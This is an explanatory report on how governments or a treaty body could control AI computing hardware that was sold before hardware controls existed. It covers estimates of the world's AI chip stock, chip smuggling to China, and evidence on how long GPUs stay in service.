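# Unrestricted computing hardware already in use, and the difficulty of adding controls to it

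## What has to be done about devices already sold

Many proposals for limiting who can develop powerful AI work through the hardware. A government or treaty body would require chip makers to build a control into every new chip, such as a lock that needs a new digital key from time to time. This rule would not affect the *unrestricted stock*, meaning all the working chips, computers and servers sold before the control became compulsory. These devices can go on running AI software for as long as they last.

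### The machines, and why they all run AI

A central processing unit (CPU) is the main chip in nearly every computer. It carries out instructions of any kind, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) was originally a chip for drawing video game graphics. It has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers and add up the results. An AI accelerator is a chip designed or adapted for that arithmetic. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, are the best-known examples. A server is a computer in a rack that runs tasks for other computers over a network. An AI server often holds eight accelerators alongside its CPUs.

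These chips can perform nearly all the same computations, but at very different speeds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Santana Gomes, 2026) reports a test in which a CPU alone ran a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at about 10 tokens (word fragments) a second. Across several model sizes, GPUs were on average 12 times faster. Gaming hardware can also substitute for professional hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that some customers have bought consumer GPUs in bulk and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

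A maker may not be able to build a general-purpose computer that runs everything except AI. The writer Cory Doctorow (2011) argued in *The Coming War on General Computation* that nobody knows how to make one that runs "any program we can compile except for some program that we don't like", a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Ongoing War On Computing*. Some proposed controls for AI chips avoid this problem by limiting the whole chip, whatever program it is running. An operating licence, for example, is a digital key that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. A licence only works on a chip that has parts to check the key, and a chip without them will run whatever its owner loads.

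Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants the development of superintelligent AI halted, had the same difficulty when they drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft uses total computing capacity instead. They measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, or 989 trillion arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision.

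### Leverage at the factory, and its end at the sale

Controls are easiest to impose at manufacture because so few companies make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier accelerators need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. A rule that binds these firms covers every new accelerator. Only a small number of allied countries would have to coordinate, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The rule would also affect few other chips, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according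 to an estimate cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

Once a chip is sold, its owner decides where it is kept, whether it ever goes online and who gets it next. This already weakens American export controls on AI chips. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls rely on someone being able to verify the end user after the sale and spot diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Santana Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. For a treaty, Koopmanschap and Barten therefore distinguish new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory, from existing ones, which owners must declare or investigators must find. Of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

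O'Gara and colleagues argue that makers are producing growing quantities of chips without controls, so the longer controls take to develop and deploy, the more hard-to-govern chips there will be. They conclude that designs needing major changes to the chip look less promising, since these could take several years to reach production, and that anything an authority can add to existing chips is "especially valuable". Their argument holds as long as chips are sold faster than they are retired, and they give no figure for the rate. The lead times are long, however. CNAS estimates that the technical work would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds about four more for the new chips to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

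Hurrying carries a risk. CNAS also warns that commercial security features usually fail against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. If a government mandates a weak lock early and owners learn to break it, those chips in practice add to the stock of unrestricted hardware. But Ansari sees a risk in waiting too long, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry and the factory leverage may not last.

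### Two kinds of regime

Two different kinds of government could have to deal with the devices already sold. One kind wants to prevent dangerous AI development, as in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training), supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

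The other kind of regime wants to stay in power. Rulers who expect AI to be useful for surveillance, propaganda or cyberattacks have a reason to keep it from rivals, and computing power is easier to withhold than ideas. The literature mentions this kind of regime as a warning about the first. Ansari reports the concern that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse chip registries. Scher and colleagues concede that centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers could all serve authoritarian abuse. They argue that the present course is worse because it might leave a superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. They may be right that this danger is greater, but the risk of authoritarian abuse would remain.

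A GPU from 2022 has no built-in operating licence, so both regimes would start with the same uncontrolled hardware and much the same tools. They would probably differ in how far they went to control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. A ruler who fears what dissidents could do with a chatbot has less reason to hold back, and may care more about who owns a machine than how fast it is.

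### Register, alter, collect or wait

Either regime can register the devices already sold, alter them, collect them, or wait for them to wear out. The treaty draft's rule covers hardware that exceeds either the combined speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory, 1,280 gigabytes. A university laboratory with 64 older GPUs, each with a fifth of an H100's speed and 32 gigabytes of memory, has the speed of only 12.8 H100s but 2,048 gigabytes of memory, so the rule covers it. A household with one gaming card that has a tenth of an H100's speed is far below both limits.

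To register the stock, an authority needs owners to declare what they have and where, and some way of checking. The laboratory presumably has invoices and could fill in the form in an afternoon, but if it doesn't declare its hardware, it is very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents by their cooling plant, while a site of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. The laboratory's thirteen fit in a server room, so the authority would have to rely on sales records or a tip from an employee. There may be no record at all of the household's card, particularly if it was bought second-hand, and the register would have to follow every later resale. Even a complete register would record only where each card is, so someone would have to inspect a card to learn what it is computing.

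A *retrofit* alters a device after its sale by adding hardware or installing new software or firmware (the low-level software stored on a device that starts it and runs its hardware). CNAS suggests that firmware updates could add early versions of an operating licence to exported chips. The laboratory's technician would have to update 64 GPUs and then keep fetching licences for as long as they run, and some office would have to issue them. The household would have to accept an update whose only effect is to limit a device it paid for. Both can decline to update the firmware, and Scher and colleagues raise this objection to remote methods. Retrofitting therefore depends on registration, since an authority can pursue a refusal only if it knows who has the card.

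The authority could collect chips without confiscating them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tax incentives or infrastructure support for small owners, such as universities and start-ups, who move their chips into large data centres. A laboratory that did this could continue its research, because its staff could use the chips remotely. They acknowledge that centralising chips this way may not be politically feasible. Households would lose much more, because a gaming card is of little use for gaming once it is in a distant data centre. The authority would therefore have to buy these cards or search homes for them.

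If the authority waits, neither owner has to do anything. The authority controls new chips and lets the old ones break or fall out of use. Santana Gomes defends waiting by pointing to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals and the phase-out of leaded petrol, both of which allowed a transition of several years while new production had to meet the stricter standard. On this view, a regime needs to govern new computing power as it enters use, and the ungoverned share will then decline.

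The comparison with leaded petrol is limited. Harm from leaded petrol depends on how much of it people burn, so the damage falls as use declines. Scher and colleagues fear a single successful AI project, so they reject the claim that new chips will soon make the old ones irrelevant. They say the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. Which measure matters seems to depend on the regime's aim. If some fixed level of AI capability is dangerous, the regime has to consider the number of chips that could reach it. A ruler who only needs to stay ahead of challengers can look at the share, and might be content to wait for it to shrink.

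### When a regime is porous

A regime is *porous* as long as devices outside its control can still do the work it restricts. Whether old hardware makes a rule porous therefore depends on what the rule restricts: training the largest models, training smaller ones, or running existing ones.

Frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s to train the largest models, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Nearly 8,000 laboratories like the one above would have to pool their GPUs to match that. Such pooling may be possible, since Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. A large hidden site is perhaps the more likely way around controls, as Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

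The laboratory begins to matter with smaller models. At half its peak speed, it would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the level the draft treaty bans, but only 18 days to perform 10^22, where supervision starts. The gaming card would need over six years to perform 10^22. How much the laboratory matters therefore depends largely on where the drafters set the limit. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and the laboratory would need 5,000 years to reach the upper figure.

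Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one. The gaming card can run a small open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Santana Gomes notes that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that someone can remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Restrictions on this sort of work would miss much of what people do on ordinary home computers.

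The same hardware also becomes more useful as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, the laboratory's five-year job would take about three weeks on the same 64 cards. This is one reason their draft restricts research on algorithms as well as chips.

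## Counts of existing chips and computers, and their capacity

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so every total is an estimate. The most complete public estimate seems to come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the growth of AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, puts the combined capacity of the AI chips sold in recent years at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At full power, those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

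Epoch calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses a slightly different measure, which compares chips at 16-bit precision. The two measures give nearly the same results for Nvidia's data-centre chips.

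### Twenty million accelerators

Epoch AI also publishes the quarterly estimates behind its total, broken down by chip model. The table below adds them up. The figures for Nvidia and Google run from 2022 to about October 2025. Those for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, and the Amazon and Huawei figures run to the end of 2025. Amazon has no entry for the second quarter of 2025, so the table uses the first-quarter figure of 425,000 chips as an estimate.

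| Designer | Chips sold (millions) | Capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | about 20.7 | about 18 |

Most of this capacity is new. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up about 15% of the units but only 9% of the capacity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which began shipping in late 2024, make up an eighth of the units and more than a third of the capacity. An authority with limited staff could therefore leave the oldest chips until last and still deal with most of the computing power.

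Google and Amazon designed over 40% of the chips, and they mostly run them in their own data centres and rent out access. Because the same company designs and owns these chips, they should be the easiest part of the stock to add controls to. This may change, since Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The total was probably near 40 million by the autumn of 2026, based on extrapolation from two growth rates in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of summaries updated in November 2026. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would turn the 16 million sold by September 2025 into about 42 million a year later. The capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Starting from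 roughly 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, that rate gives a total of about 39 million by September 2026. Both rates come from the same sales data, so the agreement between the two results provides little independent confirmation.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly two-thirds of the capacity of all the Google chips in the table.

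### How Epoch gets from revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely say how many chips they have sold, but listed companies have to report their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute estimates chip sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the quarterly revenue from data-centre computing products, which totalled $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and removes a small share for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest between chip models, using what Nvidia's executives told investors about the mix, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

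Epoch estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip brought in about $19.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025. At an average price of $37,000, that is about 521,000 chips. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the quarter's sales added about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

The price is the least certain part of the estimate. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some customers bought bare chips and others bought whole servers. If the true average price is 10% lower than Epoch assumes, Nvidia sold about 11% more chips than it estimates. Epoch allows for this by giving a range, which is 444,000 to 609,000 for the B200s in that quarter.

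Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided one good outside check on Epoch's estimates. He disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, and Epoch hasn't fully explained the difference, but this is fairly close for an estimate inferred from accounts and press reports.

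Chips from the other designers are harder to count. Epoch uses Broadcom's earnings and what the chips probably cost to make to estimate Google's purchases. For Amazon it relies mainly on a single disclosure by the company, and for Huawei on outside analysts. It calls its error ranges for Huawei "relatively unprincipled". Since Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the capacity, even a large error in the Huawei estimate would barely change the world total, though it would matter a lot for estimates of China's share.

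The database covers only flagship AI chips. It leaves out gaming GPUs, chips for self-driving cars, some of Nvidia's lesser data-centre GPUs and everything sold before 2022. Epoch says it starts in 2022 because earlier sales were much smaller and a chip probably lasts three to six years (see the next section).

### Few owners, and mostly in one country

The five largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta had about 2.3 million. A government that wanted to register most of the capacity could start with these five companies, all of which are American.

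The remaining 29% comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for almost 60 clusters of the size that frontier developers typically use for their largest training runs. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 550,000 of these in two data centres in Memphis at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies have a sizeable share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also lists a significant minority of the world's capacity under "other" customers, for which there is no definitive breakdown.

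The owner of a chip is often not its user. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably to more than 1 million, but both rented nearly all of this capacity from cloud companies. Epoch counts rented chips under the company that rents them out. An authority with a register of owners would therefore know where to send an inspector or a firmware update, but it would need the cloud companies' customer records to find out who was training what.

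Knowing who owns chips also doesn't show where they are, because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch estimates location from customs records and data on domestic production. Its explorer of chip imports, launched in October 2026, indicates that 72% of the AI capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% or so elsewhere.

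These shares are encouraging for the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which depends on a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would have legal authority over about four-fifths of the capacity without anyone else's agreement. If the 2026 total is near 40 million H100-equivalents, the other fifth would be about 8 million, which the coalition could hardly ignore.

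The capacity is also concentrated in a few buildings. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has a capacity of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. Matching that site's nominal capacity would take 7 million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100.

### Phones, PCs, consoles and ordinary servers

Billions of computing devices are already in use, but phones are the only class with several billion. Google counted 3 billion active Android devices in May 2021. Apple reported more than 2.35 billion active devices in January 2025, a figure that also includes its tablets, watches and computers.

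PCs probably number between one and two billion. Microsoft counts about 1.4 billion active devices running recent versions of Windows, and Apple's computers add to that. Games consoles number in the hundreds of millions. By the end of 2024, Sony had sold about 75 million PlayStation 5s and Nintendo about 151 million Switches.

Desktop graphics cards in use probably also number in the hundreds of millions. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million shipped in 2024, and five years at that rate would come to 175 million. Some of those will have failed, while gaming laptops, with their built-in graphics chips, would add more. Ordinary servers are the smallest class. Manufacturers ship somewhat over ten million a year, which suggests that tens of millions are in use.

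These figures do not all measure the same thing. A count of active devices includes only those that have recently connected to the company's servers. It is too low for a regime looking for hidden hardware, because it misses PCs that their owners keep offline. A count of shipments includes those PCs, but it is too high for this purpose because it also includes every PC that has since been scrapped.

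Most of the billions of devices in use matter little for AI. A phone can run a small model, but it lacks the memory and cooling for sustained training. It also has to run on a few watts, while an H100 can use 700. Ordinary servers have plenty of memory, but they do their arithmetic on CPUs, which are much slower at AI work. Of these devices, gaming cards are the most similar to AI accelerators.

### Ten million gaming cards

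Suppose ten million households each have a recent gaming card with a tenth of an H100's speed. Converting the cards to H100-equivalents requires comparing them with the H100 in the same number format, because a chip performs more calculations per second when each number has fewer bits. At 16 bits, the format in the treaty draft, the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second.

Each gaming card then performs 99 trillion, and the calculation is:

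10,000,000 × 99 trillion ÷ 990 trillion = 1,000,000 H100-equivalents

On paper, the ten million cards have about 5% of the capacity of all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025. Many cards in people's homes are slower than these. A hundred million older cards, each with a fortieth of an H100's speed, would add the equivalent of another 2.5 million H100s.

Mixing number formats can greatly inflate estimates of computing capacity. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly a fifth as many as an H100, when it does every calculation in full. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion, more than three times the H100's 16-bit figure, but that number is for 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros.

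Even a correct total of existing chips' computing capacity is an upper bound on what is usable for large AI models, partly because of limited memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and many gaming cards have 16 or less. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, before counting working space. Two H100s can just hold it, but it would have to be split across at least nine 16-gigabyte cards. Training needs several times as much memory, because the system must also store the adjustments to each parameter.

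When a model is split across several chips, they have to exchange intermediate results constantly. H100s in the same server do this at hundreds of gigabytes a second. A home connection that uploads at 100 megabits a second carries about 12 megabytes a second, which is tens of thousands of times slower, so cards linked over home connections would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

An organiser could instead give each household a complete copy of a smaller model and combine what the copies learn, but the households would still have to send and receive updates. For a model with 10 billion parameters, a full update at 16 bits is 20 gigabytes, which takes nearly half an hour to upload at that speed. The start-ups that Ansari describes have trained models of about this size across continents, and they need methods that cope with such slow links. The ten million cards are therefore much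 less useful for training than a million H100s, and perhaps useless for the largest models.

Slow links hinder running models less than training them. If a model fits on one card, a household can run it without connecting to any other, and all ten million could run their own copies at the same time. The figure of a million H100-equivalents may therefore be a better estimate of usable capacity for a ruler who wants to keep chatbots away from dissidents than for a treaty body worried about frontier training.

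Raw speed can be a misleading measure of capacity even when all the chips are in data centres. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On this index the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have evidently improved in ways that H100-equivalents don't capture, so a count in those units may somewhat overstate what older chips can do.

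### What sales figures miss

Sales figures count the chips that have left their makers but don't track what happened to them afterwards, which can matter to an authority trying to control them.

A chip's first owner may scrap it. Epoch does not subtract scrapped chips when it adds up sales, reasoning that new capacity arrives far faster than old capacity disappears. This is reasonable for the total but less so for particular models, such as the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022, some of which may already be gone.

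Owners may also sell their chips. Epoch's estimates of ownership are based on who acquired chips from the vendors, but a company that later replaces its hardware can sell thousands of chips to dealers who will split them up. Resale has probably affected only a small part of the capacity so far, because so much of it is new. It could become a bigger problem as the large cloud companies sell off the chips they bought in the boom, since buyers of used servers are likely to be smaller and harder to find.

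Some chips have been sold but aren't running yet. Vendors record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months after that. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch estimates that 16 million were operating if the delay was three months and 12 million if it was six. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, in transit or waiting for power.

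The chips in warehouses are a large part of the stock, and their legal status would depend on how a government worded its rule. If the rule applied to chips sold after a certain date, these chips would be exempt. If it applied to chips first switched on after that date, the government could demand changes before they went into service, while they are still in crates and their owners are waiting for them anyway. Epoch's count, however, leaves out the unsold chips that Nvidia and others hold.

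The world total includes smuggled chips, because someone first bought them legally, but the breakdown by owner puts them in the wrong place. Epoch's ownership figures for China leave them out.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) probably gives the best current estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's computing capacity, but roughly a third of China's.

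The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. They first looked at chips leaving the legal market, using indictments and press investigations, and found allegations covering about 280,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this number to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of the trade has come to light. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

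Another estimate was based on chips arriving in China, where selling them is legal and reporters have been able to talk to dealers. Multiplying the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one handles, and adding some for buyers who avoid dealers, gave about 700,000 chips. The range was even wider, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press reports say it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, and Epoch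 allows that none of them may have gone to China.

Other estimates are similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS assumptions about dealers for the second half of its model. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

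Trade statistics offer a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* examines server shipments from Malaysia to China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in imports, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. The gap of over $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling through a single country, though customs records can also differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a report by an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, covers six months of government records and concludes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips.

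Smuggled chips do not threaten the overall balance of computing power between countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Chinese companies would need millions more chips to come close to the American cloud companies. Smuggled chips are still a concern for a treaty, because 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for six frontier-sized clusters, and the chips' owners have already taken steps to hide them.

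How hard existing chips would be to find depends on how they are spread out. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes shipments that range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site satellites can reliably detect has about 10,000 H100s. One dealer described 200 or 300 H100s as a normal order. A customer with that many is far below the detection threshold, but has well over ten times as many as the treaty draft would allow outside a monitored facility.

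## Records of how long chips stay in service

The *service life* of a chip runs from its first use until it fails or its last owner stops using it. Published figures range from one year to ten, partly because they describe different events. A chip can break, which is the only one of these events that permanently removes it from the unrestricted stock. Its owner can switch it off while it still works, because a newer one does the same job more cheaply. Its maker can stop writing software for it. AI developers can also stop using it for their largest training runs, though it may do other work for years afterward.

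### Thirty thousand GPUs in Titan

The most detailed public record of chip failures seems to come from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan held 18,688 Nvidia GPUs at a time, but staff replaced so many that the records cover more than 30,000. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses over 100,000 GPU-years of operation.

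The GPUs failed in two main ways. In a double-bit error, two bits of stored data flip together, which the memory's error correction can detect but not repair. In an off-the-bus failure, the server's CPU loses contact with the GPU. Staff often replaced the GPU after either kind of failure. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study, silver sulphide corroding a resistor on the circuit boards caused the failures that began in 2016. Much of Titan's record therefore concerns one bad component, and another model of GPU might be more or less reliable.

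*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses only GPUs installed before 2016, because those installed later failed differently. Of the 19,319 GPUs in the older batch, 4,220 (22%) failed, 3,093 with double-bit errors and 1,127 by losing their connection to the host computer ("falling off the bus"). The off-the-bus failures and an early group of the double-bit errors both peaked when the GPUs were about three and a half years old.

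Only a few GPUs in the newer batch failed. This may be because the replacement boards were better, but the GPUs were also still young when Titan closed in the summer of 2019. Even one installed at the start of 2016 had only just reached the age at which failures in the older batch peaked.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, uses a much shorter lifespan. It cites the Titan study for an average of about 2.8 years before failure and converts this to a failure rate of roughly 30% a year. However, more than 90% of the GPUs in Titan's coolest positions were reportedly still working after six years.

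The two figures probably measure different things. Suppose 100 chips run for seven years and 20 of them fail, at an average age of three. That average leaves out the 80 chips still working, whose lifespans aren't yet known. If the 2.8 years is an average of this kind, it can't be used as the expected life of all the GPUs. Dividing the older batch's 4,220 failures by the 100,000 GPU-years gives a rate of only about 4% a year. A forecast using that rate would have nearly four-fifths of a stock of chips surviving six years, while one using 30% a year would have about a sixth.

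*GATE* also states that the replacements installed in 2017 often lasted beyond three years, which is impossible because Titan was shut down in 2019. It treats its 30% figure as covering both obsolescence and breakage, although the Titan records cover only breakage.

The 4% may be somewhat too low. Staff installed more than 10,000 GPUs from 2016 onwards, but only 4,220 of the older ones had a recorded failure, so staff must have removed thousands that still worked. Some of those would presumably have failed if they had stayed in service.

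Heat explains much of the difference between positions. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and GPUs in the bottom of the three cages lasted longest. Those near a wall, where heat escaped less easily, tended to fail sooner. Min and colleagues found that the two types of failure nearly always came early in the same places, with a correlation of 0.92. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) also reports lower survival in the top cages, but it uses the same data. How heavily the laboratory used a GPU also affected how long it lasted. An owner can therefore make old chips last longer by cooling them better or using them less heavily.

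### Failures in Meta's Llama 3 cluster

Titan's GPUs date from 2012 and used far less power than an H100. The best-known figures for newer chips come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which lists every interruption during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of the 419 unexpected interruptions, Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in the same package.

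Press reports have turned these numbers into a failure rate of about 9% a year. The calculation adds the two categories and scales them up from 54 days to a year:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1%

These are interruptions to a training job, and Meta doesn't say how many of the 220 GPUs it had to throw away. Many memory errors go away after a reset or after the GPU switches to spare rows of memory. The same GPU can cause two interruptions. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because software handled the other restarts. The remaining interruptions included 54 from software bugs and 35 from network switches and cables, none of which destroyed a GPU.

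*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of A100 and H100 errors on Delta, an American academic supercomputer, suggests that most faults are brief. All the errors on the A100s caused the loss of about 320 GPU-hours of work, assuming, optimistically, that staff could reset each GPU by itself and use it again at once. In practice, they may have to let other jobs on the server finish and then reboot it, which can take up to 48 hours. The GPU then returns to service, though the delay is expensive for the operator.

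The rate of permanent failure in Meta's cluster was therefore probably below 9% a year during those 54 days. The chips were fairly new, and the rate could rise as they age. Even at a steady 9% a year, about three-quarters of the chips would still be working after three years and 57% after six.

### The one-to-three-year claim

One often-repeated claim is that data-centre GPUs wear out within one to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributes it to an unnamed architect at Google, who advised operators to prolong a GPU's life by using it less. jsnell, a pseudonymous commenter on Hacker News, traced the quotation to a screenshot that an investment account had posted on X. The screenshot shows part of an unnamed article, and searches for its text find nothing, so outsiders cannot check who the speaker was or what data they had.

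The Titan records are consistent with the advice to use GPUs less, but not with a three-year lifespan, which is also hard to reconcile with Meta's figures. If three years were the usual limit, the failure rate would have to climb very steeply after the first year, and large operators would be replacing most of their GPUs before they had finished paying for them.

Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, has described much longer lives. He said at an event held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said in early 2026 that his company had never retired an A100 server. Amazon began renting these out in late 2020, so the oldest were over five years old. Both men have an interest in persuading investors that their hardware lasts, but they were speaking under their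 own names about equipment they manage. Their statements show that working chips of that age find users. Neither man said what share had broken, and an A100 server can stay in service for years while technicians replace individual GPUs inside it.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke points to Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. He found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set. He also cites a Hacker News comment about a university cluster that lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years. That would be under 4% a year, close to the Titan rate, but the claim is anonymous, like the architect's, and deserves no more trust.

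Perhaps the strongest evidence that chips can stay in service for a long time comes from Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the supercomputer's operators use GPUs intensively for five to six years, keeping them busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then move them to lighter work for several more years. The study therefore spreads the emissions from making the hardware over ten years.

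### What the accounts show

Companies spread the cost of a server over the number of years they expect to use it, and they have to publish that number. Microsoft and Alphabet assume six years for their servers, and Meta has assumed five and a half since January 2025. Amazon went from five years to six in 2024, then back to five for some of its equipment a year later because AI technology was developing faster. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs, assumes six years.

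The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that these periods are too long. He said Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that the old ones are worth using for only two or three years. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. For example, a $600,000 eight-GPU B200 server reduces annual profit by $100,000 if its owner assumes a six-year life, but by $200,000 if the owner assumes three years. Nvidia replied that customers base their estimates of four to six years on experience, and that A100s from 2020 were still running at high utilisation.

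The dispute is about the chips' financial value, and the number of working chips could be much the same whichever side is right. If Burry is right, an H100 will earn too little after three years to justify what its owner paid for it. But a chip can still train models after its value in the accounts reaches zero, and the owner, who has already paid for it, will keep it running as long as it brings in more than it costs in electricity and upkeep.

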